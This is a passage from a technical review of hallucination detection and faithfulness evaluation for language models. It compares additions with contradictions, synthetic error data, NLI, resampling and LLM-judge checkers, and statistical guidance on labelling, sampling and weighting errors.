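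Additions probably explain much of the failure on XSum, but not all of it. Of the errors found in BART's XSum summaries, 40% were misreadings. Many of these combined distant parts of an article, and swapping one name for another does not produce errors like that.

The best checker was accurate enough to improve a summarizer. Goyal and Durrett used it to find unsupported words in the XSum references, then left those words out of the loss when training BART. Human raters judged 46.5% of the resulting summaries factual, compared with 37.4% after ordinary training and 39.1% with loss truncation. The sample covered only 50 articles.

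### Making artificial errors more realistic

Later methods use language models to write the errors. *CLIFF* (2021) hides part of a correct summary and has a model fill the gap. In one example, the reference describes an owl found emaciated in Flintshire, and the new version places it "in a field in South Yorkshire". This is a plausible detail from outside the article, unlike a name taken from it. The method was designed to train summarizers to avoid errors, but the same examples could in principle train a checker.

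Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, had GPT-4 rewrite a chatbot's replies, once to make them faithful and once to add hallucinations, without specifying which kinds of error to make.

They then compared the errors in the rewritten replies with the chatbot's real errors. The chatbot had added an attribute to something in 54% of the real cases and a new entity in only 5%. For the rewritten replies, the figures were 53% and 16%. In FADE, Das and colleagues' artificial dataset, new entities made up 67.5% of the errors. The match was still incomplete, because 31% of the real errors fitted none of the named patterns, compared with 5% of the artificial ones.

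A small T5 checker trained on the rewritten replies had an F1 of 0.76 on conversations from OpenDialKG, compared with 0.63 when trained on FADE. On the 2022 BEGIN, training on the rewritten replies gave 0.47, compared with 0.46 for the artificial examples that Dziri and colleagues had made.

The quality of the rewritten replies may have limited the checker's performance. Zhang and colleagues read 100 of the versions meant to be faithful and found that only 51% were. GPT-4 was much better at adding an unsupported detail than at removing every one.

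### Detection rates by type of error

A checker that looks for similar text in the source may miss a contradiction, although many people think contradictions are easier to detect than additions. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that entailment checks or overlap with the source's facts can sometimes reveal contradictions, and gives the example of a summary that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the source places it in Paris. The two sentences differ by a single word, so a checker that relies on text similarity may find a very good match.

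That happened with the span detector by Yamada and Arase, which flags words that match the source only weakly. The table shows the percentage of wrong characters it found for each task.

| Type of error | Answers to questions | News summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident baseless information | 87.6% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| Subtle baseless information | 91.2% | 37.7% | 82.9% |
| Evident conflict | 14.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
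| Subtle conflict | None in the data | 18.3% | 18.3% |

An overall score can hide how many conflicts a detector misses. In answers, the detector missed six-sevenths of the conflicts but still found 82.7% of all the wrong text, because conflicts made up only 7.5% of that text. In summaries, conflicts were more common and additions were harder to find, so overall recall fell to 38.0%. More than half of the text the detector flagged was correct.

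Whether additions are easier to find than contradictions depends on the task. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) describes a detector that uses a model's attention patterns. In answers and summaries, the detector found baseless information much more often than conflicts, but in text written from data records, it found evident conflicts more often. This may be because many baseless statements about a record come from reading an empty field as "no". The model may attend to that field much as it would to a real value.

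Kaman (2026), in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion*, compared two kinds of check on 1,350 responses from RAGTruth. A source check used an NLI model to measure how strongly the source entailed each sentence. A resampling check, SelfCheckGPT, had the original model answer the same prompt ten more times and checked the new answers for contradictions with the original.

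Kaman scored links between related words in a sentence, such as "fire" and "extinguish". The figures below give the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen wrong link as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

- On evident conflicts, the resampling check scored about 0.73 and the source check 0.67.
- On subtle baseless information, the source check scored 0.81 and led the resampling check by at least 0.18.

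Resampling fails to catch additions because the new answers rarely contradict them. The model may invent the same detail again, and an answer that leaves it out is only weak evidence against it. Resampling is more likely to expose a misreading, because another attempt may give the right value. This fits the decoding experiments, in which additions seemed more systematic and contradictions seemed more like occasional errors.

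Kaman converted the NLI model's output into support, opposition and uncertainty, and this conversion shows the source check's weakness. The averages for support and uncertainty come from Kaman, and opposition is the remainder.

| Link | Support | Opposition | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Contradicts the source | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Invented | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

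Invented links have the lowest entailment scores, so a check based on entailment finds them fairly well. Contradictory links have higher entailment scores than invented ones, but their contradiction scores are no higher. The rule that flags only contradictions would therefore do badly here even on contradictions.

This may be partly because of how the program handles long sources. It splits the source into chunks of up to 300 words and keeps the one with the highest score for entailment minus contradiction. If one chunk contradicts a sentence and another doesn't mention the matter, the program will tend to keep the second.

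Since the two checks fail on different errors, combining them should help. Kaman combined both with the original model's confidence in its words and reached 0.79 overall, compared with 0.77 for the source check and 0.73 for resampling. A reviewer who read the riskiest 20% of links would find 60% of the wrong ones with the combined method, 57% with the source check and 50% with resampling. The improvement over the source check is small, given that the combined method needs ten extra answers.

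All three studies depend on RAGTruth's original labels, which miss many errors. The later re-annotation, reported in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), found errors in 676 responses that originally had none marked. Detection rates based on the original labels therefore cover only the errors that the first annotators noticed, which were probably easier to detect.

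### Language models as judges

Large language models used as judges can read a whole source and explain their decisions, but they can miss additions that are true. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), these were the most common kind of error the judges missed. For example, one summary correctly named an asteroid as Ryugu, but the name was not in the source.

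To test whether judges treat true and false additions differently, the researchers had people replace true additions with similar false ones, such as another British city in place of London. The results strongly suggested that judges miss an addition because it agrees with what they learned in training. When a model adds a fact from memory, another model that learned the same fact may therefore find the addition especially hard to catch.

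Judges seem to do better when an answer contains a false value. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested GPT, Grok and Gemini models as judges of answers from all three. The judges flagged 85% of the answers that adopted a planted false claim, but only 67% of those that gave both the false claim and the original. The planted claims seem to have replaced correct values, so the test is closer to a test of contradictions than of additions. The study does not report results for contradictions and additions separately.

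Newer models' errors may also be harder for judges to find. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) used DeepSeek and GLM models as judges to check text written from a graph of facts. Human annotators found 14 unfaithful texts in output from a fine-tuned T5, and each judge caught 11 of them. The annotators found 9 in output from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a newer model that worked from instructions alone. DeepSeek caught one of these and GLM caught none.

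These counts are small and combine all types of unfaithful text, but they affect how to read the study's wider comparison. The judges found faithfulness failures in 12% to 23% of the fine-tuned systems' outputs and 2% to 10% of the prompted systems' outputs. If the judges generally miss most of the newer models' errors, the real difference is smaller than these figures suggest.

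## How should an evaluation count and weigh the two errors?

Before running any checker, an evaluator has to decide whether to count a true but unsupported statement as an error. This choice matters more if many additions are true, and estimates of the share that are true range from about a tenth to about half.

### How many additions are true?

The low estimate, roughly one in ten, comes from Maynez and colleagues' results for BertS2S. But their annotators judged whole summaries and counted a summary as true only if everything in it was true. A summary that correctly dates the London mayoral election to 2016 therefore counts as false if it also calls the candidate "Zac Goldwin".

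Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked names, dates, numbers and other entities one at a time. In 800 XSum summaries by BART, they found 862 entities from outside the article, and 441 of these (51%) were true. One article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART correctly added his first name and his title, President of the European Commission. Entities that they could neither confirm nor disprove online counted as false, so the real share may be slightly higher.

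The difference in units explains part of the gap. If each addition independently has a 51% chance of being true, a summary with two additions has a 26% chance of being entirely true, and one with three has a 13% chance. BART was also a stronger model than BertS2S.

Cao and colleagues then tried to separate true entities from false ones automatically. They estimated each entity's probability twice, once from the rest of the summary alone and once with the article as well, assuming that the article adds little support for a false entity. A classifier compared these two probabilities, and whether the entity appeared in the article, with those of labelled examples. It was right about 91% of entities, but always answering "true" would have been right about 85% of them. The F1 score, averaged over true and false entities, is more informative because the classifier scored 82 out of 100, compared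 with about 46 for always answering "true".

For newer models, the estimates are less direct. Niu and colleagues marked 13.5% of the error spans in RAGTruth as possibly true. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 summary sentences from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and other models. They call a sentence "out-dependent" if the source entails it only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for each such sentence.

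On average across the models, about 9% of sentences were out-dependent. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations, a category that excludes out-dependent sentences. These figures cover different sets of models, so they do not give the share of additions that are true, but they suggest true additions are common enough to affect a ranking. Some of the out-dependent sentences barely add anything. For example, one source said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected six green jackets, and the summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would call that supported.

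### When should a true addition count as an error?

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define two rules. They wrote them for questions with short reference answers, but the rules work equally well with a source document:

- Under strict support, a response is wrong if it makes any claim that the source does not entail.
- Under factual correctness, a response is wrong if it makes any claim that the source contradicts, or any specific claim that is false.

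Both rules reject contradictions and false details. Only strict support rejects true additions.

The labelling rule can affect the error count more than the choice of judge. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness, then asked language models to label the same answers. With a prompt based on strict support, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the person on 385 answers, and in 381 of those it rejected an answer the person had accepted. With a prompt based on factual correctness, it disagreed on 123. Claude Opus 4.7's disagreements fell only from 127 to 112, so even strong judges can apply the same instruction differently. The effect would probably be smaller with a full article as the source, because the short reference answers used here leave out almost everything.

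Strict support suits readers who need to know what a document says, such as a lawyer reading a contract or a doctor reading a patient's notes. A true statement still misleads them if they believe it came from the document. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested AI tools on document-based questions for journalism and found that 12 of 40 responses contained a hallucination. Several were fabricated quotations. A reporter could not safely publish a quotation that isn't in the document, even if it matched the speaker's views.

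Requiring strict support from the source also avoids rewarding lucky guesses, such as a weekday added to a headline at random. Strict labels stay correct even if the facts later change, for example if an election changes who holds an office.

The case for tolerating unsupported additions is strongest when the reader needs background. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using automatic methods that split each summary into claims and check each one. When the methods checked claims against the source alone, human summaries of research papers for a general audience scored 0.69, below the models' average of 0.74. The human scores recovered when the methods also used web evidence, because the human writers had explained the science using accurate knowledge that the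 papers did not contain.

On the other four datasets, human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the models' summaries even under the source-only check. Liu and colleagues had told the models not to add information on those four datasets, but had invited them to explain technical terms when summarizing for general readers. An evaluation should likewise penalize additions only where the task rules them out.

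Whether an unsupported addition counts as an error sometimes depends on the user's question. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If a user asks who holds the office today, a newer name may be correct even though the passage does not support it. If the user asks who held it according to the document, the same name is wrong. Evaluators who label support and truth separately can later count errors by either standard without relabeling the answers.

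### How many responses does it take to measure a rare error?

Contradictions are harder to measure than additions because there may be so few of them. Suppose that a model contradicts its source in 0.6% of responses, the rate in the first version of BEGIN. A random sample of 500 responses will contain three contradictions on average, but the chance of finding none is

0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The chance of finding six or more, which would suggest at least double the true rate, is about 8%.

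Comparing two models takes far more data. If one contradicts its source in 0.6% of responses and the other in 1.2%, an evaluator needs about 3,900 responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test.

Overall accuracy can be high even when a checker misses every contradiction. A checker that labels every contradiction as an addition and everything else correctly is 99.4% accurate.

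Labelling mistakes also matter more when the true rate is low. Suppose that annotators catch every contradiction but wrongly apply the label to 1% of other responses. In 10,000 responses, they would mark the 60 real contradictions and about 99 false ones. The measured rate would be 1.6% instead of 0.6%, and most of the reported contradictions would be labelling mistakes. A second review of every response marked as a contradiction would remove most of these mistakes, and it would cover only about 159 responses.

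Targeted sampling helps with the shortage of cases. The evaluator first runs an automatic screen, then has people label many of the responses it flags and a random sample of the rest. The flagged group contains more errors than usual, so the evaluator has to weight each group by its share of all responses:

overall rate = (share flagged × error rate among flagged) + (share not flagged × error rate among the rest)

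*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports figures that illustrate the calculation for errors of all types. Its detector flagged 916 of 2,700 RAGTruth responses. According to the human labels, 80.8% of the flagged responses and 11.4% of the others contained an error. Someone who labelled equal numbers from each group and pooled them would expect an error rate of about 46%. Weighting each group by its share of all responses gives the correct rate, 0.339 × 80.8% + 0.661 × 11.4%, or 34.9%.

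When an error is rare, using a screen to choose which responses to label can considerably improve the estimate of its rate. Suppose 60 of 10,000 responses contain contradictions, and a screen flags 500 responses, including 48 of the 60. Labelling 1,000 responses at random would find about six contradictions. Labelling all 500 flagged responses and a random 500 of the others would find about 49, and would cut the standard error of the estimated rate from about 0.23 to 0.15 percentage points.

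Without the unflagged sample, the evaluator would miss the other 12 contradictions. Each contradiction found in that sample counts as 19 in the estimate, so the estimate is uncertain when the screen misses many contradictions. This can happen because some detectors find less than a fifth of conflicts.

A sample that targets certain passages can't give ordinary error rates unless it is weighted to correct for that selection. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues labelled none of the easier passages, so their results can't give an overall error rate.

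### Equal totals can hide opposite mixes

An evaluation that adds all the errors together gives each the same weight. The example below uses two invented systems that both make an error in 10% of responses, with no more than one error in any response:

- System A makes true additions in 4.5% of responses, false additions in 4.5% and contradictions in 1%.
- System B makes true additions in 0.5%, false additions in 0.5% and contradictions in 9%.

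To get a score, multiply each rate by its weight and add the results. Lower is better.

| Weighting | True addition | False addition | Contradiction | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| True additions accepted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Contradictions count triple | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 28 |
| Additions count triple | 3 | 3 | 1 | 28 | 12 |

An evaluation can reasonably weigh additions more heavily when an editor has the source open, because the editor can correct a wrong date in seconds but may have to search elsewhere to check an added claim. For someone who reads only the summary of a medical record, a contradiction is more dangerous because it replaces information that the record had right.

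Nobody has established standard weights, so it is often more useful to report the weight at which the ranking changes. Suppose System B makes additions in 1% of responses and contradictions in 9%, while System C makes additions in 14% and contradictions in 1%. If an addition counts as 1 and a contradiction as w, B's error score is 1 + 9w and C's is 14 + w. The scores are equal when w is about 1.6. Readers who consider a contradiction at least twice as bad as an addition would therefore prefer C, even though it makes more errors in total.

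Real rankings change in this way too. In FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from a tie for third place to seventh when questionable and benign hallucinations were also counted.

An error's type is only a rough guide to its seriousness. One RAGTruth source said that most of a group of injured people had travelled to Kathmandu by road, and a model wrote that a team had airlifted them. This is a contradiction, but for many readers it would matter less than an invented dosage in a medical answer. Where the consequences vary this much, annotators can grade each error's severity separately from its type.

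### Copying and deletion can raise a support score

Many evaluations report the share of claims that the source supports. A summary with 18 supported claims and two unsupported ones scores 90%, while a single sentence copied from the source scores 100%. For this reason, Maynez and colleagues recommend combining entailment scores with a comparison to a reference summary. When they selected summaries by entailment, the summaries were more faithful, but ROUGE-1 fell to 35.9, from 38.4 for the best single system. Copying causes a similar problem in dialogue, where CTRL's faithful replies often did not suit the conversation.

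Deleting claims that are probably unsupported works just as well as replacing or rewriting them. Mulakkayala and colleagues split the 916 flagged RAGTruth responses into 7,926 claims and had a language model estimate how likely the source was to support each one. They then compared deleting every claim rated less than 50% likely to be supported, replacing those claims with text from the source where possible, and rewriting them where possible.

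Deletion left 64.3% of the text, and rewriting left 80.1%. According to one automatic judge, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 93.6% to 54.4% with deletion and to 65.2% with rewriting. Two other judges also ranked deletion first, although all three were unreliable about absolute rates and flagged hallucinations in most responses that people had labelled clean. A hallucination score alone would therefore favour deletion, even though it discarded the most text.

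Much of that text was probably sound. Of the rejected claims that the team could match to RAGTruth's human labels, only 40% overlapped a marked error. Those labels miss many errors, so the true figure may be higher, but deletion did remove some supported content. For example, it removed a claim that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, although the source supported the possible prison term and only the date was unsupported. Deletion also removed about a quarter of the text from responses that people had labelled clean.

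An evaluation should list the points that a good response should include and report how many the system covers. This measures quality better than the amount of text left does. In one restaurant description, for example, the replacement method swapped a claim about the ambiance for a complaint about the menu, and the new sentence counted as retained text. Huang likewise argues for measuring faithfulness, factual correctness, informativeness and coverage separately. An evaluation should also report the refusal rate separately, because a system that declines every question never contradicts a source.

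### What a report should state

Evaluators should state what they counted, because the unit can greatly change the ratio of unsupported additions to contradictions. Cao and colleagues counted entities, such as names and numbers, and found 862 from outside the article and 55 that misrepresented it, or about 16 to 1. Goyal and Durrett counted errors of every kind in summaries by the same type of model on the same dataset, and found a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The annotators also differed, but a count of entities will miss many misreadings, such as a wrong verb.

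If each output gets only one label, readers need to know which label annotators check first, because BEGIN's published order could hide most contradictions. It is safer to let annotators give an output both labels and to report how many outputs get both.

An evaluation needs explicit rules for opinions, inferences and vague remarks. Ding and colleagues first ask whether a sentence states any fact, which removes offers such as "would you like to learn more?" from the count. If a sentence has two reasonable readings, they keep the label for each reading. One summary said that a chemical plant had moved because of "pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

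An evaluation should report annotator agreement for each distinction its results depend on. In FaithBench, agreement fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class, even after the annotators had discussed their differences. Before discussion, it was sometimes as low as zero. High agreement doesn't show that the annotators applied the intended rule. Two annotators who both reject true additions will agree even if the benchmark is supposed to measure truth.

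An evaluation should report separate rates for additions and contradictions, each with its own margin of error. A useful result, with invented numbers, might read: "In 4,000 randomly chosen responses, 12.0% had only additions, 0.7% had only contradictions and 0.3% had both. The total contradiction rate was therefore 1.0%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 1.4%. A third of the additions were true, and the responses covered 81% of the required points."
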